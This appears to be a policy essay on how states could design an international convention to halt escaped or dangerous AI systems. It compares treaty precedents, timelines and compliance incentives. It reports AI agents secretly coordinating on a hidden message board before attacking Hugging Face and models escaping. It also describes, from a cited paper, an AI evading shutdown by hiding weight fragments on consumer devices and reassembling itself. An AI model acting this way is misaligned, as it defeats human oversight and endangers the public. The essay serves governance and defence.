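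China's cybersecurity rules are more specific. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within an hour. If an AI system broke into a Chinese power company's network, Beijing could learn of it the same day. Neither the plan nor the reporting rules require China to tell another country. The new line to Washington could carry such a warning, but the two governments would first have to agree on what to report over it.

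### The cryptographic weaknesses disclosed in December

Governments were still exchanging AI warnings case by case at the end of 2026. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, reported that each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the US government first. They did not name the affected algorithms or explain their methods, and they saw no immediate threat to the public.

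The US government then briefed the British government. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). On 2 December, three days before the public announcement, the US National Security Agency had urged the most sensitive American networks to move faster to newer cryptographic standards, which the weaknesses do not affect. The US government therefore seems to have known about the weaknesses by then.

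This informal route worked well for the governments it included. The companies reported a danger before anyone had used it to cause harm, and a second government's experts were able to confirm it because a mathematical weakness is the same in every country. Experts would find it much harder to confirm a report that a model had escaped, since the evidence might be on one company's servers.

The route also left most governments out. Banks and ministries worldwide use the same cryptography, but nothing published by 5 December showed that the US had warned China, or most other governments, in advance. An intelligence service that knows of a weakness in other countries' encryption has a reason to keep quiet about it. The new US-China line might not have applied either, because a discovery made during testing is not clearly an "incident".

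The institution that leaders proposed in September might have handled the case worse. A model that can find such weaknesses has plausibly crossed a capability threshold, so the institution would have convened states. But a meeting of more than a hundred governments could have leaked enough for an attacker to find the weaknesses before anyone had replaced the algorithms. People who discover security flaws usually tell those who can repair them first and publish the details later. Under an AI agreement, the first notice could likewise describe the danger and the protective steps without revealing the method.

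Even a vague warning can cause financial losses. Bitcoin, which relies on cryptography, fell sharply after the announcement, according to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026). The Financial Times reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, one of the most widely used standards. Investors who did not know which algorithms were safe had reason to fear that Bitcoin's were not.

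### Agreements adopted after a crisis

Researchers have proposed three main ways to replace such improvisation, which differ mostly in when states would have to commit themselves. Wilkinson and colleagues' Chatham House paper recommends off-the-shelf treaties, which would require the least commitment in advance. Diplomats would write each treaty in modules, so that governments could adopt the parts that fitted the crisis. The treaties would rely on existing bodies for enforcement where possible. Crossing an agreed red line would trigger particular procedures. For example, if somebody used AI to help design a biological weapon, states might have to report the threat.

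Some of this could start without a treaty. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together the financial authorities of the major economies, already has arrangements for coordinating during a crisis and could extend them to shocks caused by AI. Wilkinson and colleagues also propose giving national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, a formal role in emergencies.

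The best argument for this approach is that governments might adopt it. The United States and China are unwilling to accept binding limits now, so a plan that requires their consent in advance may produce nothing. But they lose little by letting their diplomats discuss a draft. After a disaster, leaders want to be seen acting and opponents of regulation lose influence, so a finished text has a good chance of adoption. The nuclear accident conventions followed this pattern, with the IAEA's guidelines as the draft.

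The main weakness is that the text has no effect until states adopt it. Wilkinson and colleagues accept that its use would depend on political will at the time, which their case studies suggest could be missing during a loss of control. They find that crises are most likely to produce lasting rules when the harm affects all major powers equally and nobody can deny what went wrong. COVID-19 met neither condition, and governments spent much of the pandemic blaming one another. If a dangerous system came from an American or Chinese laboratory, the other country would have an obvious culprit, and the two might not agree on the facts.

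After states adopt a treaty, it must also enter into force. States adopted the amendment on hydrofluorocarbons, the paper's main precedent, in October 2016, and it entered into force in January 2019. Diplomats could let an AI treaty take effect after only a few states join, as they did with the nuclear notification convention, but it would probably still come too late for the emergency that prompted it.

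### An agreement that stops development beforehand

MIRI, a research organisation in California, thinks states may not survive the first emergency. It fears superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost every task, and wants governments to prevent its creation until they know how to build it safely. Its draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have the United States and China lead a coalition that restricts AI training and bans research that would make the restrictions useless.

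The draft would prohibit training runs that use more than 10^24 operations (individual calculations). Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, probably took about twenty times as many. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need supervision. Governments would also have to register any cluster above the 16-H100 threshold and keep it in a monitored facility.

The two limits fit together. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision commonly used for training, so 16 of them running at full speed would need

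10^24 / (16 × 10^15) = 62.5 million seconds, or about two years

to reach the prohibited level. Real training runs achieve perhaps half the chips' full speed, which would make it four years. A cheat with one small hidden cluster would therefore make slow progress, though one who linked many such clusters, or found a more efficient training method, could go faster.

The strongest argument for this plan is that it makes speed less important. If nobody builds the most dangerous systems, states do not have to detect, verify and stop one within hours. The agreement would also leave governments much better prepared for a smaller emergency, because they would know where the large clusters were and inspectors would already have access to them. Without a register of these clusters, officials might spend the first day of a coordinated shutdown finding out which facilities to contact.

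The plan's main weakness is that it requires the greatest sacrifice from the United States and China before any disaster has persuaded them to make it. MIRI's researchers acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist, and Trump's remarks in Shenzhen also suggest this. There are some signs of change. The News International reports that Bessent argued in October for slowing down increasingly powerful models and doing more to protect crucial systems. But supporting a slower pace is a much smaller step than letting Chinese inspectors into American data centres.

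MIRI's draft agreement also keeps current AI applications available, so existing models could still cause emergencies. The models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were already running when they escaped. States that adopted the agreement would still need a procedure for such emergencies.

### Powers that governments already have

A third approach is to adapt emergency rules that are already in force, as *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* suggests for China's disaster planning. Some international rules could also be adapted. Under the constitution of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, a member may suspend international communications with all or only certain countries if it immediately notifies the other members. The constitution binds both the United States and China. The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime requires its parties to keep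 a contact point available around the clock and lets them ask one another to preserve computer data quickly. The United States has joined that convention, but China has not.

National law can work even faster. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards against misuse. Three days later, the US government sent the company an export control order restricting foreign access to both models, and Anthropic withdrew Fable from public use in response, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. The government later lifted the restriction on Fable. It had got a leading model off the market without a treaty or a new AI law, although it had written its export rules to keep technology from other countries rather than to stop a dangerous system.

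The best argument for relying on existing powers is that governments can use them immediately, without first persuading a parliament or a rival state. Officials know the procedures, and courts have interpreted many of the laws. A government could also prepare at little expense by asking its lawyers now which laws would let it disconnect a data centre, and by fixing any gaps they found.

But no international rule obliges a state to switch off a data centre because another state asks. The June order worked because Anthropic is an American company that chose to comply. If a system were running abroad, a government could use the telecommunications rules to block traffic from that country. This would also block a great deal of legitimate traffic, and the system would keep running and could still reach the government's own country through any third country that had left its connections open.

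## What would an AI emergency convention contain, and how much time could it save?

A convention could require states to switch off computers in an emergency. Most of its other clauses could come from agreements that states have already accepted. Judging by past emergencies, an automatic trigger could cut the time needed to halt a system in five countries from about eight weeks to just over two days. That would be fast enough for some AI emergencies but far too slow for others.

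### Nine clauses

The following clauses are an illustration. No government has proposed them, and the deadlines are guesses at what states might accept.

| Clause | Illustrative rule | Closest precedent | Does the precedent cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Contact points | An office open day and night, and a named authority that can order a halt | Nuclear notification convention, Health Regulations | Yes, except for the power to halt |
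| 2. Duty to notify | Notice within 24 hours if someone steals a model's weights, or if a developer cannot confirm within an hour that it has stopped every copy | Health Regulations | Yes, for the deadline |
| 3. Verification | A first reply within 24 hours and inspectors on site within 48 | Health Regulations, Chemical Weapons Convention | Only the reply |
| 4. Declaration | The head of a technical body declares the emergency | Health Regulations | Yes |
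| 5. First halt | Host states halt the named system for 72 hours | Oil sharing | **No precedent** |
| 6. Deemed consent | Two hours of silence count as agreement | Ship boarding | Partly |
| 7. Review and restart | The halt ends unless the host states vote to extend it | Health Regulations, oil sharing | Partly |
| 8. Compensation | A common fund pays for lost computing time | Nuclear assistance convention, oil spill funds | Partly |
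| 9. Exercises | Frequent communication tests and brief live shutdowns | Nuclear exercises | **No precedent** for live shutdowns |

### Warning and checking

Contact points take little effort to set up and save hours. WHO's amended *International Health Regulations (2005)* require each state to confirm its contact details every year, name a national authority to coordinate how it applies the rules, and adjust its laws if necessary. An AI convention would have to require more, because an office that cannot order a halt can only pass the message on. Some host states may lack that power. In August 2026, American lawmakers were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026).

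The contact list should include developers and data centre operators. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, considers a case in which a developer notices a serious problem in another company's system. Reaching the right people at that company and persuading them to shut the system down could take hours or days.

Drafters could adapt the Early Notification Convention's list of what a notice should contain. A state reporting an escaped model could give the time and presumed cause of the escape, the model's abilities, the known locations of copies, and the accounts and network routes it might use to spread. As in the nuclear convention, the state would send the information it had and add the rest later.

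Verification is harder to arrange. The Health Regulations entitle WHO to a quick reply but not to an inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the United States, China and Russia have all joined, a member that suspects another of cheating can demand a "challenge inspection". The convention's executive council can stop it only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. Inspectors can arrive 12 hours after the suspected state receives notice, but that state may then keep them outside the site for up to 108 hours. Five days is too long for an escaped AI system, and states have apparently never used the procedure. A requirement to admit inspectors within 48 hours would therefore be new. States might accept it more readily if inspectors examined server logs and network traffic rather than model weights.

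### From the alarm to the halt

One official would declare the emergency after consulting the host states but without needing their consent, as WHO's Director-General does. The official would need a technical staff able to judge a developer's evidence within a day. No international body for AI has such a staff, so states would have to create one or give the task to their national AI safety institutes.

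The first halt is the most important new element. The oil treaty is its closest precedent, because it requires each member to order its own companies to give up something valuable. But members have never activated that system, and sharing oil does not usually give a rival a military advantage, as halting AI work might. To limit disruption, the halt would apply to particular jobs or servers, and to a whole data centre only if its operator could not separate the dangerous system from the rest.

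Deemed consent would need an addition to work on land, because a host state's silence does not by itself shut down a data centre. Each host state could therefore give its operators a standing order to carry out a declared halt after two hours unless the national authority forbids it. NATO's air policing jets already take off under standing orders, but those orders come from the alliance's own commanders.

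OpenAI uses a similar default internally. When its monitoring system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot prove within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity.

Standing orders would also create a new target for hackers, since a forged declaration could shut down data centres in several countries at once. Operators would need a secure way to check that an order was genuine, and at least two people should have to approve it.

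States could also use deemed consent to keep the convention's thresholds up to date, as they did when they amended the Health Regulations. However, WHO notes that the amended text applies to only 182 of the 196 parties. If a major host state were not bound by an AI amendment, governments would be working from two sets of rules during an emergency.

### Circuit-breakers and escalation

Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) distinguishes accidental from adversarial loss of control so that the response can match the danger. An accidental loss of control results from how systems interact, for example when many AI agents compete for resources faster than people can supervise them. In an adversarial loss of control, an AI system deliberately tries to escape human control.

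Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers for accidents and escalation for threats from an adversary. Circuit-breakers are automatic measures that people install beforehand and can quickly reset, such as those stock exchanges use to halt trading when prices fall too fast. In escalation, officials at higher and higher levels approve increasingly severe steps, and each step stays in force until checks confirm that the threat has gone.

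Both kinds of response come in three classes:

| Class | Scale | Circuit-breakers | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most a single facility | Automated kill switches, isolated test environments, human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, isolating the system |
| 1 | Significant restrictions on infrastructure | National emergency shutdowns, limits on computing | Cutting networks, denying computing power, coordinated international response |
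| 2 | Widespread shutdown of critical infrastructure | Shutdowns across several countries | Shutting down power and production |

Governments should move up a class when the incident is causing roughly as much damage as the stronger measures would cause. A system on rented servers in five countries would probably belong in Class 1. Gruetzemacher expects the step up from Class 0 to be large, because a system that has spread beyond one data centre is unlikely to be in only two or three.

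The framework is weakest on international coordination. It lists shutdowns across several countries among the Class 2 circuit-breakers, yet Gruetzemacher also warns that circuit-breakers generally do not suit Class 2, because a false alarm would cause so much harm. Gruetzemacher names the "missing discussion of the need for international coordination" as one of the paper's most significant limitations, and acknowledges that no country could deal with a widely distributed system without either getting other countries' cooperation or violating their sovereignty.

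It also does not explain how officials would tell an accident from an adversary's action, and they may not be able to on the first day. A convention could avoid this problem by starting with the same short halt in both cases. The halt would work like a circuit-breaker, and anything longer or broader would follow the escalation model and require a decision by ministers.

### Restart, payment and practice

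A halt that expires automatically suits an accident but is risky when the AI system is an adversary. Gruetzemacher describes how a system might hide pieces of its weights on many consumer devices, along with a small program that monitors the news. When reports suggested that governments were relaxing their measures, the program would reassemble the system. The danger would then be about as great as before, and the system would have learned from its first attempt.

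However, states would probably refuse a halt with no end date. As a compromise, the halt could work like WHO's temporary recommendations, which expire unless extended. It could end after 72 hours unless a majority of the host states voted to continue it. Once it ended, operators could restart in what Gruetzemacher calls a "safe mode", running only what they need for diagnosis until they have confirmed that the threat is gone.

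The host states would also need a test for when to lift the halt. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) separates recovery into four layers: containing the system, restoring control over it, repairing technical damage and repairing damage to society. A halt achieves containment at most. The convention could require that control be restored before a full restart and leave both kinds of repair to national governments.

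The international oil spill funds are a better model for payment than the nuclear assistance convention because they share costs more widely. The convention lets helpers reclaim their costs from the country that asked for help, and under a similar rule a poor country might hesitate to request a halt that could cost foreign companies millions. Companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea pay into the oil funds according to the quantity, and the funds compensate people harmed by spills. Data centre operators could pay into an AI fund according to their computing capacity. The oil funds pay for damage from real spills, but an AI fund would also have to cover shutdowns that turned out to be unnecessary, because otherwise a host state would have a financial reason to object to every doubtful alarm.

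ControlAI proposes exercises in which all advanced AI services shut down for five minutes every six months, with penalties for companies that do not take part. It also points to the Moscow–Washington hotline, which operators test with messages every hour. Two drills would take up only 0.002% of the year, though the disruption would last longer because some services take much longer to restart than to stop. Hospitals and other critical users would need exemptions or backups. The nuclear exercises simulate accidents without shutting down working reactors, so states could start with a live test on a few servers in each country. Even a test that small would show whether operators recognised an order and had the authority to carry it out.

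### A timetable for five states

Suppose a developer discovers that copies of its model are running without permission on rented servers in states A to E. The clock starts at this discovery, so it leaves out the time needed for detection. Three arrangements are possible: no agreement, an agreement that only requires notification, and a convention with an automatic trigger. The timetable uses these durations:

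| Stage | No agreement | Notification only | Automatic trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | 67 hours (Chernobyl, 1986) | 24 hours (Health Regulations deadline) | 24 hours (same deadline) |
| Verification | 21 days (evidence after the attacks of September 2001) | 21 days (same case) | 24 hours (Health Regulations deadline for a first reply) |
| Decision | 1 to 32 days, depending on the state | 1 to 32 days, depending on the state | 2 hours (ship boarding) |
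| Action | 6 hours (invented) | 6 hours (invented) | 6 hours (invented) |

For the decision stage, each state takes as long as governments took in a different real case:

| State | Decision time without an automatic trigger | Halt with no agreement | Halt with notification only | Halt with automatic trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 day (NATO, invasion of Ukraine, 2022) | Day 25 | Day 23 | 56 hours |
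| B | 2 days (NATO, drones over Poland, 2025) | Day 26 | Day 24 | 56 hours |
| C | 11 days (oil stock release, 2026) | Day 35 | Day 33 | 56 hours |
| D | 13 days (NATO, Patriots for Turkey, 2012) | Day 37 | Day 35 | 56 hours |
| E | 32 days (NATO, defence of Turkey, 2003) | Day 56 | Day 54 | 56 hours |
| **All five** | | **56 days** | **54 days** | **56 hours** |

The results depend on several assumptions:

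- Decisions that groups of governments made together stand in for the decisions of single governments.
- Each stage starts only when the previous one has finished.
- States accept a first halt on the strength of a preliminary reply, without full proof.
- Every state has the legal power to halt the servers, and its operators can find them.
- With the automatic trigger, no state objects.
- The system does not move to a sixth state in the meantime.

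State E is the slowest to act in the first two arrangements, so it determines when the full shutdown happens. With no agreement, A has halted its copies by day 25, but the system keeps running elsewhere for another 31 days. Faster action by A, B, C or D would not bring the full shutdown forward. A notification agreement saves only 43 hours, because a warning does not shorten the long arguments over evidence and action.

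The saving would be much smaller if governments cooperated well. Suppose that without an agreement they gave notice within a day, as Japan did in 2011, verified the facts within another day, as NATO did after the missile strike on Przewodów in 2022, and all decided within a third day. With six more hours to act, the shutdown would take 78 hours, and the automatic trigger would save 22 of them. The saving could reach almost eight weeks, and it is greatest when at least one government is slow.

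An objection would undo most of the time saved. If E refused within the two hours and then took 32 days to change its mind, the full shutdown would take 34 days. The other four states would have halted their copies after 56 hours, but their 72-hour halts would expire on the sixth day. Those states would have to keep extending the halts for four more weeks, at growing cost, while the copies in E kept running.

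### The chance that all five agree

The timetable assumes fixed times, but nobody can know beforehand how a government will behave on the day. Suppose each state has a 0.9 probability of agreeing within a day, and the decisions are independent. The chance that all five agree in time is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59, or 59%.

Now suppose that silence counts as consent and each state objects with a probability of 0.02. The chance that nobody objects is

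0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.90, or 90%.

The probabilities are invented, but they illustrate how deemed consent helps. Of the 10% chance that a state fails to agree, eight percentage points come from slowness and two from objections. Treating silence as consent removes only the eight points that come from slowness.

The difference grows with the number of states:

| States | All agree within a day | Nobody objects |
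|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 96% |
| 5 | 59% | 90% |
| 10 | 35% | 82% |

This is an argument for asking only the states where the system is running, rather than every member of the convention.

Governments do not decide independently, because allies tend to follow one another and rivals may do the opposite. Depending on how their decisions are linked, the same individual probabilities could give a 50% to 90% chance that all five agree and a 90% to 98% chance that none objects. Deemed consent therefore does at least as well as requiring explicit agreement in every case.

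The weak point is the assumption that every state is equally unlikely to object. If one of the five is a rival with a 50% chance of objecting, the chance of a complete shutdown falls from 90% to 46%. Winning over that government would then help more than shortening every deadline in the convention.

### Days against seconds

A company can stop its own models much faster than five governments can. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system behind the company's 35-second halt. The system covers research workloads and is designed to stop output even if the system itself fails. Gruetzemacher similarly recommends that circuit-breakers disconnect by default if they are compromised.

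The 56-hour procedure takes 5,760 times as long as those 35 seconds, but the 35 seconds start only after someone gives the order. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting something worrying, and its staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. The whole process can therefore take about an hour, nearly all of it before the order. It also could not stop a stolen copy on a rented server abroad.

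The value of saving days depends on how fast the danger grows. Suppose the number of copies doubles every week. After 56 hours there would be 26% more than at the start, and after 56 days 256 times as many. At that rate, a shutdown might be possible only with the automatic trigger. If the number doubled every eight hours, there would be 128 times as many after 56 hours, probably in far more than five countries.

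A convention would therefore help most in slow emergencies. A thief who has stolen a model's weights may need days or weeks to find enough computers to run it on a large scale. A system might also spread by renting a few servers at a time to avoid attention. Gruetzemacher describes a short period in which a capable system has escaped but still depends on computers that investigators can identify. If that period lasts a week, a 56-hour procedure would finish in time, but a negotiation lasting several weeks would not.

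Some dangers develop slowly and then speed up. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had worked together for months before the July attack on Hugging Face, leaving each other notes on a message board that employees did not know about. If anyone had found the board, they would have had plenty of time to act. The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to California's lawsuit. A 56-hour procedure that began with the first intrusion would have finished only as the attack was ending.

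In the fastest emergencies, such as a chain reaction among trading agents or an attack on a power grid, the damage could be done within minutes. Only circuit-breakers already installed in data centres and networks could act in time. A convention could require host states to install them, set common standards for when they trip, and make each state tell the others when one does. Governments would then use the slower procedure to decide whether to keep the systems off and to look for copies the circuit-breakers had missed.

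## Would states carry out a shutdown they had promised?

The 56-hour timetable assumed that no host state would object, but a government that has signed the convention may still object when a shutdown is requested, or agree and then do nothing. The delay then comes from conflicting interests. Deadlines and deemed consent cannot remove these conflicts, just as NATO's silence procedure could not remove them in the 2003 dispute over Turkey.

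### What a host state stands to lose

A host state may have to halt its own leading AI company while a foreign rival keeps working. Leaving aside its reputation and any sense of duty, the government gains from the halt only if

harm avoided at home + penalty for refusing > lost business + ground lost to rivals

Suppose a halt would prevent an expected $20 billion of harm worldwide, including $2 billion in the host state. The company would lose $1 billion of business, and the government values the ground lost to the rival at $3 billion. With no penalty for refusing, the government would refuse, because the halt would cost $4 billion and prevent only $2 billion of harm at home, even though the worldwide benefit would be five times the cost. A fund that repaid all the lost business would not change the decision, because the remaining $3 billion cost would still exceed the $2 billion benefit.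 If the rival had to halt as well, the only cost would be the $1 billion of lost business, and the government would agree.

These figures are only an illustration. A government that feared a catastrophe at home would estimate the avoided harm to be much higher, and its interests would match everyone else's. But on the first day nobody would know how serious the danger was, and the government with the most to lose from a shutdown would have a reason to believe the lowest estimate.

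Some foreign leaders and aides think the United States does not want to address the risks of a technology that is driving its growth and share prices, according to *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*, a Wall Street Journal report (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026). Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, said he heard the American president saying that only beating China mattered. In June 2026 the US government did get a leading American model off the market, but it acted on its own judgement, not at another state's request.

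### How often allies have kept their word

Nearly a third of states went against WHO's travel advice during the West African Ebola epidemic, but they had never promised to follow it. Military alliances are a closer comparison, because governments make a demanding promise in peacetime and have to keep it in an emergency.

*Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (Leeds, Long and Mitchell, 2000) compared what states did with what they had promised, and found that they honoured 74.5% of the alliance commitments tested by war. Two studies from the 1980s had put the share at about a quarter, but they measured only whether states joined their allies' wars. Many alliances apply only to a particular enemy or region, and many do not oblige the members to fight.

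In 2018 Berkemeier and Fuhrmann used the same approach and got a much lower figure. Storm (2023), in *Measuring alliance reliability*, a report for Norway's defence research institute, compares the two studies. Leeds and colleagues covered 1816 to 1945, while Berkemeier and Fuhrmann continued to 2003. They found that states had honoured 50% of all commitments, and 41% of promises to defend an ally. Storm also gives the number of cases in each period, which makes it possible to work out how far the rate for defence promises fell:

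| Period | Promises tested by war | Honoured | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1816–1944 | 59 | 36 | 61% |
| 1945–2003 | 43 | 6 | 14% |
| Total | 102 | 42 | 41% |

The fall probably overstates how unreliable allies became. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann counted a defence promise as kept only if the ally entered the war, which meant contributing at least 1,000 troops or losing at least 100 in battle. By that standard, the United States kept none of its promises after 1945. One of its supposed failures was the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958, when American warships escorted Taiwanese supply convoys and helped to break a Chinese blockade. Two more were in the 1969 war between Honduras and El Salvador, both of which the United States had promised to defend. Postwar treaties are also vaguer. Most American ones let each ally decide what action to take, as NATO's Article 5 does.

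The figure is also lower because attackers tend to avoid countries with dependable allies, so wars mostly test the weaker alliances. According to Storm, war tested 53% of the defence alliances in force before 1945 but only 19% of those in force afterwards. The data also leave out NATO's response to the attacks of September 2001, because the attacker was not a state.

A newer estimate falls between these two. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025), in *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, conclude that members fulfilled about two-thirds of the alliances that were called on in war over two centuries. They also find that reliability was lower after 1945, particularly in alliances with several members, but a few closely related cases account for much of the difference.

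If five host states each decided independently whether to keep their promise, the chance that all five would keep it is 23% at the rate of 74.5%, 13% at two-thirds and 3% at one-half. States should keep a shutdown promise more often than that, since switching off servers for three days demands far less of them than going to war. But a host state would be acting against its own company, whereas an ally fights another country's enemy. Selection could lower the odds here too, because a thief who knows which governments are likely to refuse can rent servers there.

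A state with an unreliable ally can reduce its risk by forming alliances with several other states, a strategy that *International reputation and alliance portfolios* examines. Extra members do not offer the same protection in a shutdown agreement, because a system hosted in five states can still run in one of them even if the other four keep their word.

Leeds (2003), in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, examined which states broke their promises to allies between 1816 and 1944. Major powers and nondemocratic states did so more often, which Leeds argues is because they suffer less for it. States were also more likely to fail their allies if their power or their way of making policy had changed since they signed. This is discouraging for an AI convention, because its two most important host states are major powers, one of them is not a democracy, and AI may change the balance of power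 between them. The convention could require each new government to reconfirm its standing orders to data centres, so that a change of mind would show before an emergency.

### Easy promises and hard ones

States comply with most of their treaties, and some scholars have concluded that enforcement hardly matters. They think states break rules mainly because the text is unclear, they lack the means to comply, or circumstances have changed. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, call these scholars the "managerial" school and accept that compliance is generally good, but point out that states choose which treaties to sign. They compare judging treaties by compliance to judging school orchestras by their wrong notes. An orchestra that rehearses less may make no more mistakes than before, because it has switched to easier music.

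A deep treaty requires states to act very differently from how they would have acted without it. Many arms control treaties were shallow. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers at roughly the existing level. Their next agreement, in 1979, left room for 50% to 70% more nuclear weapons.

Downs and colleagues use a model of two countries that start with 100% tariffs to show why deep treaties need enforcement. If one country cheats, the other punishes it by raising its own tariffs again for a number of periods. Two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5%. As the cuts grow, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of cooperating, so the punishment has to last longer. Even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

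In an AI convention, naming a contact point or taking part in an exercise is a shallow duty, while halting a leading company's system is a deep one. Years of prompt notices and successful drills would therefore be weak evidence that a government would order the halt. In the example of the reluctant host state, refusing was worth $2 billion more than complying, so only a penalty of more than $2 billion would change its decision, and none of the nine illustrative clauses contains one.

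The regulation of oil tankers is a possible model for enforcing a shutdown. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but tankers discharged three to thirty times the limit. States then required tankers to have separate ballast tanks, and ports could detain or turn away a ship without the right certificate. A day's detention cost the operator about $20,000, and compliance became almost perfect.

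Members of an AI convention could require data centres to install a tested shutdown mechanism, and refuse to buy computing from operators without a certificate showing they had done so. Inspectors could check the mechanism when there is no emergency and the host state has less reason to resist. In an emergency, the host state could still forbid operators to use the mechanism, but it could no longer blame a technical problem for the failure to shut down.

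### Strong duties or many members

If deep duties need penalties, some states may prefer not to join, and members may prefer to keep others out. Downs and colleagues describe a strategy of admitting only states that will rarely have to break the rules, so that members can set and enforce stricter ones. They suggest this may be why many deep agreements have few members and large ones tend to be shallow, though they leave open whether states have to choose between depth and broad membership.

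Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed narrow agreements that all countries could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, at a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September 2026. Most governments have already renounced biological weapons, so such a ban would require little of them, much less than a promise to halt a domestic company at another country's request.

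The evidence that stricter treaties attract fewer members is mixed. *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* (Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, 2013) compared more than 200 global environmental treaties. Treaties with specific obligations had fewer members, but monitoring and enforcement made no significant difference. Offers of financial or technical help raised membership substantially, and dispute-settlement procedures also raised it. The comparison covers only concluded treaties, so it misses any strict proposals that failed in negotiation.

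There may also be no trade-off if members can accept different levels of obligation. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* cites the political scientist Michael Gilligan for this argument. Every member of an AI convention could agree to give notice and answer questions, while only states with large data centres would accept the duty to halt, in return for money from the compensation fund. This would probably attract many members, but the heaviest duty would still fall on the few states whose participation matters most, and other members could not make up for their absence.

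### An exit with a price

Negotiators can make a strong duty more acceptable by adding an escape clause, which lets a state suspend an obligation without breaking the agreement. In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, Rosendorff and Milner (2001) model two governments that first bargain over the penalty for using such a clause and then repeatedly set their trade barriers. Neither government knows how strongly its own industries will demand protection in future. Without an escape clause, a government under intense pressure may break the agreement, and cooperation may collapse. The clause lets that government accept the penalty and return to the rules in the next period. The other government tolerates this because it may need the same relief later.

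In the model, escape clauses can make agreements easier to reach and longer-lasting if the penalty for using them is set at the right level. If the penalty is too small, governments use the clause all the time and the agreement achieves little, but if it is too large, they abandon the agreement when the pressure becomes severe. Under world trade rules, a country that uses the traditional escape clause has to negotiate compensation with the exporters it harms or face equivalent retaliation.

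The reluctant host state would pay any fee below $2 billion to avoid a halt, and would carry out the halt if the fee were higher. But a fee of $50 billion might make it leave the convention. Drafters would have to guess the right amount years in advance, for a technology whose value is changing quickly.

Opting out also does less harm in trade than in an AI emergency. If one country raises a tariff for a year, the others can carry on trading, but if one host state pays to opt out of a shutdown, the dangerous system keeps running. The clause should therefore never excuse a state from containing the system. It could let a host state keep a hospital service running, for example, if the state cut the system's other connections, let inspectors confirm this and paid the fee. A government that would refuse a complete halt might accept those terms.

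### Misuse, dependence and secrecy

A government could also report a danger it does not believe in, to interrupt a foreign competitor. Something similar happens in trade, where anti-dumping rules let countries act against imports sold at unfairly low prices. Rosendorff and Milner cite research that calls these rules a "poor man's" escape clause, because industries can use them to limit competition more cheaply than through the official one.

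A false alarm that halted a 90-day training run for 72 hours would lengthen it by only about 3%, because the developer could resume from its last saved version. An alarm every month would add about 10%, which might matter in a close race. The convention already gives the decision to the head of a technical body rather than to the accuser. It could also limit how many unfounded requests a state may make, and require a state that asks for a halt to a foreign training run to pause comparable work at home for the same 72 hours. A state that raised a false alarm would then lose time too, and the host state would have less reason to fear falling behind. However, the pause requirement would also discourage honest requests, so it should not apply to a state that only reports a danger.

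A shutdown could also hurt people who depend on the system. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, Afina and Lewis (2023) observed that developers increasingly build AI for mass use, and warned that relying on it too heavily in critical infrastructure could be a serious vulnerability. A government that knows a shutdown would cause an outage, but is unsure how dangerous the system is, has a legitimate reason to wait.

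In many emergencies, a halt would not have to interrupt the service the public uses. If a thief is running a stolen copy on rented servers, officials can halt those servers while the developer continues to serve its customers. Keeping the service running is harder when the model itself is faulty and every copy is suspect. Hospitals and banks could then switch to an older model or to manual work, but only if they had prepared for it. Some of the people affected would live in countries that use foreign AI services and have no vote among the host states. A compensation fund that paid only data centre operators would not cover them.

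Military AI systems are the hardest case, because a government will not readily tell a rival that one of its systems has escaped or let inspectors near the machines. States have cheated on military limits before, even on warships, which are much harder to hide than software. Downs and colleagues describe the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s as the most ambitious arms control agreement ever, and the one with the most violations. Japan broke the rules systematically and often in secret, and one of its cruisers was 20% larger than announced. The United States failed to detect most of these violations, and two of its own aircraft carriers were about 3,000 tons over the limit.

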